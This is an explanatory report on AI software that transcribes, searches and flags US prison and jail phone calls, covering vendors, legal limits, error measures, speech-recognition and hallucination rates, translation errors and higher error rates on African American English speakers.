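# AI monitoring of prison phone calls: accuracy, dialect bias, accountability and procurement

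## How prison calls are recorded, searched and flagged

Prisons and jails in the United States record the phone calls incarcerated people make, except calls to lawyers. For a long time, staff listened to only a small share of the recordings, mostly after something had gone wrong. Since about 2017, a growing number of institutions have bought software that transcribes calls, searches or scores the transcripts, and passes certain calls to an investigator. A *call monitoring system* is software that records, transcribes, searches or scores calls from a prison or jail, and a *vendor* is a company that sells one.

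Prisons hold people who have been convicted and sentenced, while jails, usually run by counties, hold mostly people awaiting trial. The same products monitor both groups and the people they call. Vendors and agencies publish almost no figures on how often the software gets a call wrong, so much of the evidence on its errors has to come from tests on similar speech or from reasoning about how its components work together.

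### The path of one call

A person calling from a county jail enters a personal identification number (PIN), which ties the call to their account. The federal prison phone system controls who may call, keeps a record of each call and bills the caller, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of Bop Phone System, 2002* (2002), and county systems do much the same. A PIN is weak proof of identity because phone minutes work as currency inside, and prisoners trade, borrow and seize one another's PINs, according to The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call* (2026). Vendors sell voice matching partly to detect callers using someone else's PIN.

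The phone system then plays a legally required warning that the jail records and monitors calls, and it records the call until someone hangs up. If the man had called his lawyer, it would have been a *privileged call*, and the authorities would have had no right to listen. But The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* reports that people in several states have sued the phone company Securus for recording such calls.

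Software now turns the recording into text using *automatic speech recognition* (ASR). The vendor may use another company's ASR. LEO Technologies, the company behind a system called Verus, has used Amazon's. A search program then looks through the transcript for listed words and phrases. Some newer systems also give the call a risk score or run the transcript through a language model. If the call matches, the system raises a *flag*, a signal that a person should review it.

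The person who reviews an alert may work for the vendor. Francescani (2019), in *US prisons and jails using AI to mass-monitor millions of inmate calls*, reported that LEO Technologies placed its own investigators inside the agencies that hired it. The investigators added local prison slang to the search lists and alerted law enforcement when the software detected suspicious language. In more recent publicity, the company promises that "qualified personnel" will review alerts but does not say who employs them (LEO Technologies, 2026).

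If the reviewer thinks the call matters, a report goes to jail staff, the police or both. Records that Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski obtained from Suffolk County, New York, for *AI surveillance takes U.S. prisons by storm* show that intelligence from Verus went to more than two dozen law enforcement and immigration agencies and divisions, as well as to LEO's current and potential customers elsewhere.

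The consequences for the caller depend on what is reported. Staff may send a counsellor after talk of self-harm, or start disciplinary proceedings after a suspected breach of the rules. Loss of phone privileges has been among the federal penalties since at least the Bureau of Prisons' *Telephone Regulations and Inmate Financial Responsibility* (1994). The police may also act on a call, as in an example from Birmingham, Alabama, that officials described to Francescani. A man arrested in 2017 phoned relatives, asked them to fetch a locked camera case from his car at the tow yard, and read out the code for the lock. LEO's system picked up the call, and officers got a search warrant and reached the car before the family did. The camera case held three grams of cocaine, two grams of heroin and some alprazolam, a sedative.

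That call was unusually plain, and a physical search could confirm it within hours. Many flags can't be checked that way. A word misheard in transcription becomes a false match in the search, and a reviewer who reads the transcript without playing the recording may pass the mistake on.

### The companies and their reach

LEO Technologies, also known as LeoTech and based in Austin, Texas, has marketed Verus since 2017. The core product transcribes, translates and searches calls. The company has added Verus Voice AI, which identifies speakers by their voices, and Verus Vision AI, which analyses camera footage. Verus ION, launched in July 2026, combines the output of the other products with records such as visitor logs and medical files, and ranks the results by priority.

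Its two larger competitors, Securus and ViaPath (formerly Global Tel Link, or GTL), run the phone service itself, so they already handle the calls. Securus has sold Investigator Pro, a voice-matching tool, for over a decade. Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes* reported that Securus has also built a language model from years of prisoners' calls and messages. ViaPath sells tablets and markets call monitoring too. This kind of analysis began as an optional extra, but The Marshall Project found that many of the phone companies have since made it a default part of the service, so a sheriff can get it without asking for it.

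According to LEO figures published in Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract* in May 2026, Verus is in more than 250 facilities and has covered more than 4.2 billion minutes of communications, or about 8,000 years. Those facilities make up under 4 percent of the country's nearly 7,000 correctional institutions, but LEO's count excludes Securus and ViaPath customers and gives a large state prison the same weight as a small jail.

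More agencies are seeking these systems. Besides the new federal contract, Ohio's legislature has set aside money for software to transcribe and analyse every call from the state's prisons. In August, the sheriff's office in New Orleans announced a plan to use AI to monitor inmates' communications at its jail, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026). In October, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sought a system that would recognise both detainees and the people they call by voice, as Kimery reported in *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* (2026).

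The same month, Russia's prison service published a draft order that would let software transcribe and translate prisoners' foreign-language calls, a job prisons now bring in interpreters to do, according to Kommersant's *ФСИН предложила изменить правила общения осужденных с родственниками по телефону* (2026). Radio Svoboda's *Во ФСИН предложили использовать ИИ для анализа разговоров заключённых* reported a separate Russian proposal that would have AI look for signs of aggression in prisoners' conversations.

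### Why agencies want automation

Prisons have far more calls than staff can listen to. The most detailed early account is *Criminal Calls* (1999), a review of the federal Bureau of Prisons by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The bureau recorded every call except prearranged ones with lawyers, and staff listened to about 3.5 percent of them. Phones were available for an average of 18 hours a day, but prisons had staff on duty to monitor calls for only 14 hours on weekdays and 12 at weekends. Staff could play the recordings later but rarely did.

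The monitoring that did take place was often poor. At the Atlanta penitentiary, officers' standing instructions should have produced 135 monitoring reports a day, but officers filed between zero and 16. Five of the nine phones for monitoring were broken. None of the monitors the inspectors met had formal training in recognising coded language, and at the nine institutions they visited, nobody on the monitoring staff was fluent in French, Russian, Chinese or Arabic. Some federal prisons had no monitor who spoke Spanish.

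Meanwhile, prisoners were arranging serious crimes by phone. The inspectors surveyed all 94 federal prosecutors' offices, and the 72 that replied listed 117 recent prosecutions for such crimes, 11 of them for murder or attempted murder. Anthony Jones, a Baltimore drug dealer, had used prison phones to order the killing of two witnesses he suspected of testifying against him. One died, and the other survived several gunshot wounds. The Drug Enforcement Administration reported 12 further cases, none of which prison staff had detected.

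It is harder to say how much crime those numbers represent. Prosecutors do not index cases by whether a prison phone was involved, so they answered largely from memory. The Bureau of Prisons objected that a hundred-odd prosecutions was tiny compared with its total inmate population. Fine (2000) gave the inspectors' reply to the Senate in *Use of Prison Telephones by Federal Inmates to Commit Crime*, arguing that an agency will find few cases if it hardly listens to its calls and keeps no statistics on phone abuse. That seems right, and the 117 cases are a minimum. They show that the harm is real and sometimes lethal, but not what share of calls involve a crime.

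John Shaffer, a former prison official who worked in Pennsylvania's prisons and jails for 31 years, told Francescani that the lack of staff to monitor every call was still among the field's biggest operational problems. A 2019 RAND Corporation study for the National Institute of Justice ranked unmonitored communication third among the most pressing priorities in corrections. Software can at least process every call, at any hour. Officials also credit it with preventing suicides, which the police chief of Oxford, Alabama, called its most valuable use. The evidence that it prevents suicides consists of statements by officials and the company.

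The inspectors did not expect technology to fix the problem, and two of their cases show why. Rayful Edmond, who had controlled much of Washington's cocaine market, went on dealing by phone from the Lewisburg penitentiary. An officer listening to a call caught him soon after he arrived. The bureau told the FBI, which asked it to keep a close watch, but the inspectors found no sign that the bureau ever disciplined him. He was still brokering cocaine in 1994. Jones kept full phone privileges even after his murder conviction. A better detector would have changed little in either case, because the information was already there and nobody acted on it. Fine proposed to the Senate that the number of calls be cut until staff could listen to a larger share. Agencies that buy automated monitoring instead leave the number of calls unchanged and have software do the first round of listening.

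### Why courts allow it, and who is on the line

Federal wiretap law generally forbids intercepting a phone call without a court order unless one party consents. Courts have tended to find that a prisoner who keeps talking after hearing the warning has consented. The Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Safley* (1987) that a prison may restrict prisoners' constitutional rights if the restriction is reasonably related to "legitimate penological interests", such as security. Federal rules also treat phone use as a privilege. Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski describe the result as "wide scope" for surveillance that serves safety or fights crime.

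Monitoring has limits, and some jails have come close to them. In Calhoun County, Alabama, officials used Verus to find calls in which prisoners vouched for the jail's cleanliness, hoping the recordings would help against lawsuits. In Suffolk County, the system flagged a call in which a man told his father that the jail was hiding a COVID-19 outbreak and discussed whether to contact the media. A report on that call went to nearly a dozen jail staff and to LEO employees. The jails did not need a court's approval for these searches. Stephanie Krent, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, said after reading the emails that protecting the reputations of the people who run a jail "is not a legitimate goal".

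Consent is a weak justification for monitoring, because people who refuse to be monitored often lose touch with their families. Phone calls are often the only way to reach family, as Prison Phone Justice's *An AI model from Securus aims to expand phone call monitoring* points out, and callers commonly pay for the calls that supply the system's data. People who stop calling home to protect their privacy also lose a benefit that the Bureau of Prisons recognises. Its policy, which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General summarised in 1999, is that these calls help people return to society and reduce reoffending.

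Many of the callers have not been convicted. Bianca Tylek, who directs the advocacy group Worth Rises, told Francescani that most people in jail are awaiting trial and many are there because they cannot afford bail. Two people facing the same charge can therefore be monitored very differently before trial, because investigators get the calls of the one who cannot afford bail.

The mother in the example has not been charged with anything, yet the system transcribes and searches her words along with her son's. Her voice may also be kept. Manríquez reported in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (2026) that ICE's proposed system would build *voiceprints*, numerical profiles of voices, from calls already in its archives, including the voices of people outside. The agency told prospective contractors that it had not yet decided how long to keep them, Manríquez also reported. A relative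 whom an investigator links to a gang because of a call may never find out. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski that people often cannot discover whether they are on such a list, or how to get off it.

### How to measure a flag's errors

People affected by a mistaken flag can do little about it, so it matters how many flags are mistaken.

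A *classifier* is a program that sorts items into classes, in this case calls that deserve attention and calls that do not. Many classifiers give each call a score and flag it when the score passes a *threshold*. The table uses invented numbers to show how such a program might sort 100 calls.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly concerning | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless | 12 | 84 | 96 |
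| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

- The *base rate* is the share of all calls that truly contain what the system looks for: 4 of 100, or 4 percent.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly concerning calls that the system flags: 3 of 4, or 75 percent.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless calls that it flags: 12 of 96, or 12.5 percent.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged calls that are truly concerning: 3 of 15, or 20 percent.

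A vendor could truthfully say that this program sorts 87 of 100 calls correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 96 right. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless as a measure when concerning calls are rare. Lowering the threshold for flagging a call might catch the fourth concerning call, but it would also send the investigator more harmless ones. Raising it would have the opposite effect.

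Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only one call in 1,000 were concerning, the same program, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, would flag 75 concerning calls and about 12,500 others out of every 100,000 calls. Its precision would fall from 20 percent to 0.6 percent.

The base rate in real prisons would be useful to know, but the published evidence on it is little more than opinion. Shaffer told Francescani that most calls are "innocuous". A former FBI agent told the inspectors in the 1990s that few calls from Lewisburg were legitimate calls to family and friends. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, a private company that studied calls from Lorton, a prison outside the federal system, in 1998 thought a very high number might be going to targets of ongoing investigations. However, a call to a suspect need not be about a crime.

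Suffolk County's records are the closest thing to an actual count. Between April 2019 and May 2020, the county used Verus to monitor more than 2.5 million calls, which led to 96 "actionable intelligence reports", or about one for every 26,000 calls. These figures give neither the base rate of concerning calls nor the system's precision, because the system may have missed concerning calls and some of the 96 reports may have been mistaken. Calculating the precision would also require the number of flagged calls that reviewers dismissed.

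## Errors in turning recorded speech into text

Keyword searches, risk scores and summaries are all based on the transcript, so a transcription error can affect any of them. No vendor or agency appears to have published a word error rate for prison calls. The available figures come from other kinds of speech, some similar to jail phone calls and some much easier to transcribe.

### How the software chooses words

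Older automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems had separate components for matching audio to speech sounds, matching those sounds to written words, and estimating which words tend to follow which. Modern systems do all of this in one model trained on a huge collection of transcribed recordings. Both types look for the most probable sequence of words that fits the sounds, as Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*.

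In the classic formulation, speech recognition software scores each candidate sentence by multiplying how well it fits the sound by how common it is, then outputs the candidate with the highest score. Suppose a caller on a crackly line says "he's got the gum", and the sound fits "gum" slightly better than "gun", by an invented 0.6 to 0.4. If "gun" is three times as common after those words, also an invented figure, "gum" scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and "gun" scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the transcript reads "he's got the gun". On a clear recording, the sound would fit "gum" so much better that it would score higher despite being less common.

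Automatic speech recognition (ASR) often produces fluent text even where it has the words wrong, because the less information the recording contains, the more the output depends on what people usually say. One man whom Harrington and colleagues recorded said "I were like- just messing about". The transcript has "I don't like just messing about", which replaces his regional grammar with a more common phrase that means something else.

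A human transcriber who can't make out a phrase can mark it as unintelligible, but many ASR systems have no such option. Srivastava, Chou and colleagues collected human transcripts of Chicago police radio for *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024). Transcribers marked at least one stretch as unintelligible in about 13 percent of the transmissions. The off-the-shelf models tested in the paper, OpenAI's Whisper and Nvidia's NeMo, could not output that label. Harrington and colleagues found 69 stretches of speech that they could not reliably make out. Their ASR system offered words for 57 of them (83 percent) and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

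### What the word error rate leaves out

The standard measure of ASR errors is the *word error rate* (WER). Someone prepares a careful transcript of the recording and compares the machine's transcript with it, word by word. A wrong word is a substitution, a missing word is a deletion and an added word is an insertion.

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Harrington and colleagues show the weakness of this measure with a man who says "I was at home".

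| Machine transcript | Error | WER |
|---|---|---|
| He was at home | "He" for "I" (substitution) | 1/4 = 25% |
| I was home | "at" missing (deletion) | 1/4 = 25% |
| I was not at home | "not" added (insertion) | 1/4 = 25% |

If a man says "I was at home" on a call and police want to know where he was during a robbery, transcribing it as "I was home" does no harm. "He was at home" attributes his alibi to someone else, and "I was not at home" is close to a confession. All three have a word error rate of 25 percent, because each contains one error and the man spoke four words. The measure also counts trivial differences, such as "going to" for "gonna", and it can exceed 100 percent if the software adds enough words.

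### 1,341 errors on clean recordings

Harrington and colleagues examined transcription errors one at a time to see what they consisted of. They took about five minutes of conversation from each of 13 British men aged 19 to 29, all from Bradford or Leicester. The men wore microphones at the neck in a quiet room. The researchers removed the other speaker from the recordings and transcribed them with CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper.

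The transcripts contained 1,341 errors, affecting about 10 percent of the content. Substitutions made up 59 percent of the errors, deletions 37 percent and insertions 4 percent. Nearly half the substitutions involved content words such as nouns and verbs, but pronouns were the class replaced most often. In 17 places, the software swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, as when "both of us" became "both of you". Such an error could seriously mislead an investigator trying to work out who took part in something.

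The researchers judged that 88.5 percent of the substitutions lost the original meaning, though some of these hardly matter, such as "I don't know that" for "I didn't know that". About half of all substitutions made no sense in context, which gives a reader a chance to notice them. The more dangerous ones lost the meaning but still read plausibly and sounded like the words spoken, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". These made up 26.5 percent of all substitutions, or roughly 210 errors in 65 minutes of speech, about three a minute.

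The software transcribed names unreliably. It got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13, and it turned "Eccleshill", a district of Bradford, into "a cool little". At one point it dropped eleven seconds of speech, or around 50 words.

The true error rate on these recordings may be higher than 10 percent because the researchers left the 69 unintelligible stretches out of their count. They also made their reference transcripts by correcting the machine's output, and kept finding errors they had missed in earlier rounds. However, CrisperWhisper now has a newer version, and Harrington and colleagues report an error rate of 5 to 12 percent on spontaneous speech for the best system on a public leaderboard.

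Error rates also varied widely between speakers. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) found WERs from 3.06 to 32.39 percent for individual speakers in the same recordings. Nine of the 13 men fell between 6 and 8.5 percent. The man with the worst transcript spoke fast, articulated loosely and often broke off in the middle of a word.

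### Why prison calls are harder

Telephone systems commonly sample sound 8,000 times a second, which captures only frequencies below 4,000 hertz (*TeleASR-Amharic*, 2026). That removes much of the hiss that distinguishes an "s" from an "f". Speech recognition models trained on full-range audio tend to do worse on telephone recordings.

Other known causes of error include background noise, people talking over each other, slang and strong emotion. All of these seem likely when someone calls home from a shared phone in a noisy housing unit. Callers also use nicknames and names of relatives and streets that may be rare in a general-purpose model's training data.

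Some callers will lower their voices so that people nearby can't listen. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares speech recognition products on recordings of 107 people who read the same passage normally and in a whisper. With one setup of OpenAI's Whisper model, the word error rate rose from 1.5 percent for normal speech to 11.5 percent for whispered speech. With another, which discards audio that a filter classes as non-speech, it rose from 1.0 to 42.9 percent, almost entirely because the transcripts left out words. Error rates for several other products, including Google's Gemini, changed by less than one percentage point, so the effect depends heavily on the system a vendor uses.

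The public data closest to prison calls is probably CallHome, a collection of real American phone calls, mostly between friends and relatives. *Beyond Fresh Starts* (Chattopadhyay, Erdmann and Ostendorf, 2026) tested two live-transcription models on CallHome and on Switchboard, a collection of phone conversations between strangers. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) tested two larger models on CallHome. *Responsible ASR* (2026) covers customer-support calls, and *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) covers police body-camera footage. *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio* (Loakes, 2024) used 44 seconds of a band rehearsal, with several people talking at a distance from the microphone, as a stand-in for a covert recording.

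| Audio | Source | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Calls between strangers (Switchboard) | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 10.2–12.4% |
| Calls between friends and family (CallHome) | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 13.5–15.4% |
| Calls between friends and family (CallHome) | Waldendorf and colleagues | 18.7–20.9% |
| Customer-support calls in English | *Responsible ASR* | 27.2–29.5% off the shelf, 12.3% after further training |
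| Police body cameras | *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* | 32.4% |
| Chicago police radio | Srivastava and colleagues | 47.5–50.8% off the shelf, 27.3% after further training |
| Covert-style recording | Loakes | 50% at best |

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. The body-camera figure rests on only 484 words, and the rehearsal contained only 116. The tests on the rehearsal date from 2023 or earlier, so current systems would probably do better. The Switchboard results overstate the models' accuracy, because both had trained on other calls from the same collection. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also transcribed each side of the call separately, which largely avoids overlapping voices. People also find police radio hard to transcribe, and the human transcribers' versions typically differed from one another by 26 to 29 percent.

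Further training on similar audio cut the error rate by nearly half on police radio and by more than half on customer calls. Vendors have access to years of prison calls and could train on them, so their systems may well have lower error rates than off-the-shelf systems. As a rough guess, a general-purpose system would have a WER of 14 to 30 percent on an ordinary prison call in American English.

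A 2020 fact sheet from LEO Technologies describes Verus as built on an Amazon language service with a focus on "transcript accuracy", but gives no error rate. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) reports that Amazon's service, Microsoft's, Rev.ai's and Whisper had nearly the same word error rate on recordings from a poetry archive. They may still differ on bad audio. On the band rehearsal, Loakes got only a few fragments from Amazon's service, including "relatively unpayable" for "relatively OK", and far more of the speech from Whisper.

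### How transcription errors reach the search

Suppose a monitoring system searches for a three-word phrase in transcripts that have 90 percent of words right. If each word's chance of being right were independent of the others, the whole phrase would be right about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 80 percent word accuracy, this would fall to 51 percent, and at 70 percent, to 34 percent. Errors in the phrase can make the search miss calls, which lowers the system's sensitivity.

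Errors cluster within a call, because a burst of noise or a mumbled sentence spoils several words in a row. If the ten errors in a 100-word passage form one unbroken run, about 88 percent of its three-word phrases survive, compared with about 73 percent if the errors were independent. In the tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, errors were also concentrated at the start of a speaker's turn, where the word error rate for the first word was between 28 and 51 percent, far above the overall rate.

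Errors are also concentrated among particular people. By the same rough calculation, a three-word phrase in Wormald and Harrington's recordings would be transcribed correctly about 91 percent of the time for the man the system transcribed best and 31 percent for the man it transcribed worst. An average of 73 percent could therefore describe a system that works well on most callers and very badly on a few.

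Finally, the words an investigator cares about may be harder to transcribe than average. Wei and Zhao (2026), in *KeyASRBench*, tested seven systems on podcasts and discussions and counted how often each got selected names and technical phrases wrong. In English, the word error rate (WER) ranged from 6 to 9 percent, but the error rate on these key phrases ranged from 7.5 to 22 percent. In one sentence with a WER of 1.69 percent, the only wrong word turned the product name "Claude Code" into "Cloud Code", so a search for the name would have missed the sentence.

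WER was also a poor guide to which system to choose. The system with the lowest English WER, 5.95 percent, got 14.9 percent of key phrases wrong, while another with a WER of 6.27 percent got only 7.5 percent wrong. The test clips over-represent speech that gave the first system trouble, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, an agency that wants to search for phrases should ask for the error rate on phrases.

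Errors can also create false matches. In another invented example, callers say "gun" 10 times and "gum" 200 times. The software transcribes nine of the ten "guns" correctly but turns 5 percent of the "gums" into "gun". The transcripts then contain "gun" 19 times, and 10 of those are false. When a listed word is rare and a similar-sounding word is common, even a small rate of confusion can produce more false matches than true ones.

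### Text for words nobody said

ASR systems sometimes write words that correspond to nothing in the recording, which researchers call *hallucination*. The part of Whisper that produces text is a language model that takes the audio as input. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that this model tends to keep producing likely text when the audio contains little or no speech. One widely used version of Whisper wrote words for 61.9 percent of 42 clips of room noise without speech, and for 97 percent of 600 music clips.

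Transcription software can also invent words when it processes phone recordings. *Robocalls* (2026), an analysis of spam calls, reports that "thank" was by far the most common word in Whisper's transcripts of recordings with little speech, probably because "thank you" is one of the phrases Whisper most often invents. Prison calls contain ringing, recorded announcements and long silences, so the software has many opportunities to make this error.

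Transcription software hallucinates much less often where people are talking. Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips of speech through Whisper for a 2024 study, which Zolkepli summarises. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38 percent of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or made up associations between people. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused for longer. Harrington and colleagues found only one error of this kind, a fifteen-word utterance that the software transcribed twice, but their recordings were clean and CrisperWhisper's developers designed it to hallucinate less.

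Waldendorf and colleagues classed 16 to 21 percent of transcribed utterances from family phone calls as hallucinated, compared with 1.1 percent for English speeches in the European Parliament. The phone figure is probably too high because the researchers tuned their automatic rule for detecting hallucinations on parliamentary speech. The rule combined word error rate (WER) with loss of meaning, so a badly misheard sentence on a noisy call could meet it without containing anything invented.

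*HALAS* (2026), by Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, used human labellers to check how seven ASR models transcribed company conference calls. All seven invented text, in 21 to 44 percent of clips, but these are not everyday rates because the researchers picked clips on which the models disagreed. Much of the invented text was stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay". However, even for the models with the mildest errors, a language model acting as judge rated more than a quarter of the hallucinations as severely changing the meaning. Hallucinations also appeared in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25 percent, so a low WER doesn't rule them out.

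The obvious remedies can cause other errors. A filter that removes silence before transcription may also remove whispered speech, which is how one of the Whisper setups lost so many words. Training a model to produce no text when nobody is speaking can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper trained partly on non-speech audio. It produced words for 16.7 percent of the silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1 percent of the phrases people actually said, compared with 69.8 percent for the original. Adding computer-generated speech that contained the commonly invented phrases worked better. His best model produced words for 2.4 percent of the silent clips and recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases, but it still produced words for nearly half of the real recordings without voices.

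These rates all come from Whisper and other downloadable models, so they may not apply to Amazon's service or to whatever system a vendor uses now.

### Calls in other languages

Verus can search for Spanish terms and translate Spanish transcripts into English, according to LEO Technologies' fact sheet. Translation can add errors to those already in the transcript, and the company gives no error rate for either transcription or translation.

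Transcription alone is often less accurate outside English. *Responsible ASR* reported word error rates of 37 to 49 percent for off-the-shelf systems on Hindi customer calls, compared with 27 to 30 percent on English ones. Further training reduced the Hindi rate to 16.6 percent. For Spanish, the gap can be small. The two models tested by Waldendorf and colleagues on European Parliament speeches had error rates of about 9 percent in Spanish and 7 percent in English. Those were formal speeches recorded with good microphones, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on family phone calls.

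Many families switch languages in the middle of a sentence. Some ASR systems keep using the first language they detect, so they may transcribe words from the other language as similar-sounding words in the first. Even in recordings that were almost entirely in English, Harrington and colleagues found "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi, transcribed as "good monkey". In Wei and Zhao's tests, systems got 19 to 46 percent of key phrases wrong in Chinese clips, many of which contained English product names.

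A translation program then works from the transcript, including its errors, and may turn a garbled sentence into smooth English. Spanish speakers also usually drop the subject of a sentence, so "lo tiene en la casa" can mean that he, she or formal "you" has it at home, and the program has to choose one for the English version. If it chooses wrongly, the transcript may appear to show that the wrong person has drugs or a gun.

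There appears to be no public error rate for translated prison calls, but transcription and translation errors compound. If the software transcribes 73 percent of three-word phrases correctly and translates 90 percent of those into the English words on the search list, a search will find about 66 percent of the original phrases. Staff may also be able to read only the translation, and a reviewer who doesn't speak Spanish can't correct its errors by listening to the recording.

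## Dialect and unequal error rates

LEO Technologies describes Verus as a "non-biased, objective tool". It says the software analyses only the words transcribed from a call, not the caller's identity, and cannot search by federally protected classes such as race. The company also wrote that Verus was not a biometric tool, but it now sells Verus Voice AI to identify speakers.

Software that never receives a caller's race can still treat callers of different races differently. This happens if it transcribes some people's speech less accurately than others', or if the program that analyzes the transcripts classifies the same message differently depending on the dialect. Researchers have found both effects in similar software. None of the studies described below used prison calls or counted flags, so they can't show how large either effect is in Verus or a competing product.

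Most of the evidence concerns *African American English* (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammatical rules and pronunciation. Speakers may leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". They may also use "be" for something that happens regularly, so "he be walking to school" means he usually walks to school. Not all Black Americans speak AAE, and the way people speak it varies by region, age and situation. Some studies compare Black speakers with white speakers, while others compare speech with more or fewer features of AAE.

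### Transcription tests since 2020

In the best-known test, published in 2020, Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with Black and white Americans through speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate (WER) was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, or 35 and 19 errors per 100 words, and all five systems showed a substantial gap. The gap was equally large on a subset of identical phrases, so differences in wording can't explain it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of what companies disclose about AI incidents, classes the result as a risk that the five companies did not disclose before or after the study. Amazon has supplied LEO's speech recognition.

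A gap of that size affects searches for phrases more than searches for single words. If errors were independent, the software would transcribe a three-word phrase correctly about 53 percent of the time for the white speakers and 27 percent for the Black speakers. A search would miss more of what Black callers say, including things they might want staff to notice. LEO credits Verus with a part in 88 suicide prevention incidents in 2019, but software that makes more errors on one group's speech is also less likely to detect someone in that group talking about suicide.

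Later tests have mostly found smaller absolute gaps. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) tested four models that learn mainly from audio without transcripts. It used interviews with AAE speakers and with young white speakers of mainstream American English, and matched the clips for age, gender and length. All four models did worse on AAE. The most accurate, Microsoft's WavLM, had an error rate of 28.1 percent on AAE and 21.3 percent on mainstream American English.

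*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested speech recognition systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on recordings of 16 people from the Pacific Northwest, four each from Black, white, Chicano and Yakama (Native American) communities. The speakers read single words inside a fixed sentence, "write ___ today". The systems' average error rate was 20 percent for Black speakers and 15 percent for white speakers. Amazon's system was the most accurate, at 9 and 7 percent. The researchers ran the systems in 2022, and four people per group is a very small sample.

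The largest recent comparison, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), tested nine downloadable models on about 26,500 recordings from Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of Americans reading the same set of prompts aloud. Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups in every model. The difference from white speakers was statistically significant in every model except Whisper-large-v3.

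| System | Speech | Source | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five commercial systems | Interviews | Koenecke and colleagues | 35% | 19% | 1.8 |
| WavLM | Interviews | Chang and colleagues | 28.1% | 21.3% | 1.3 |
| Average of four commercial systems | Word lists | Scott and colleagues | 20% | 15% | 1.3 |
| Amazon | Word lists | Scott and colleagues | 9% | 7% | 1.3 |
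| Whisper-large-v3 | Read prompts | Ginjala and colleagues | 10.2% | 9.4% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Read prompts | Ginjala and colleagues | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 |

The rows don't show a trend over time, because each study used different recordings and the later studies mostly used easier speech. People who read a prompt aloud use the prompt's grammar, so the Fair-Speech results include AAE pronunciation but not AAE grammar. On a phone call, pronunciation and grammar would both affect the transcript.

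The last row shows why one number isn't enough to judge whether the gap has closed. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made fewer errors on Black speakers than any other model in the test, but it had one of the larger ratios of Black to white error rates because it made hardly any errors on white speakers. Qwen would transcribe a Black caller more accurately than Whisper would, but it would still be three times as likely to get any given word wrong for him as for a white caller. A prosecutor or jail officer reading the two callers' transcripts would have no reason to trust one less than the other. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the error rate for each group and the relative gap, which seems right.

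There is also evidence that developers can reduce errors on natural speech. Chang and colleagues cite an error rate of 11.2 percent for Google's Universal Speech Model on interviews with Black speakers. Google trained the model on 12 million hours of audio, much of it spontaneous speech from YouTube.

When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30 percent of the audio in the Fair-Speech recordings, the ratio of error rates between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups shrank in every model. It also shrank in most models under the heaviest background noise. The ratio shrank because the transcripts became bad for everyone, so a smaller ratio on a noisy jail line would not mean that callers were getting more accurate transcripts.

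Researchers have paid more attention to measuring the problem than to who should be accountable for it. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, reviewed 44 papers on speech recognition and AAE or similar varieties. Of these, 31 came from machine learning and language processing, and only two from linguistics. They found little work on how affected communities could govern these systems. They list surveillance and policing among the settings where a misrecognised word can directly affect someone's safety.

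### Pronunciation, grammar and training data

Many of the errors follow regular features of AAE pronunciation. Speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so "test" sounds like "tes". In Chang and colleagues' transcripts, the four models together transcribed "it's" as "is" 461 times and "and" as "an" 207 times. Scott and colleagues found that errors on Black speakers' words also often coincided with vowel differences, such as pronouncing "pen" and "pin" alike.

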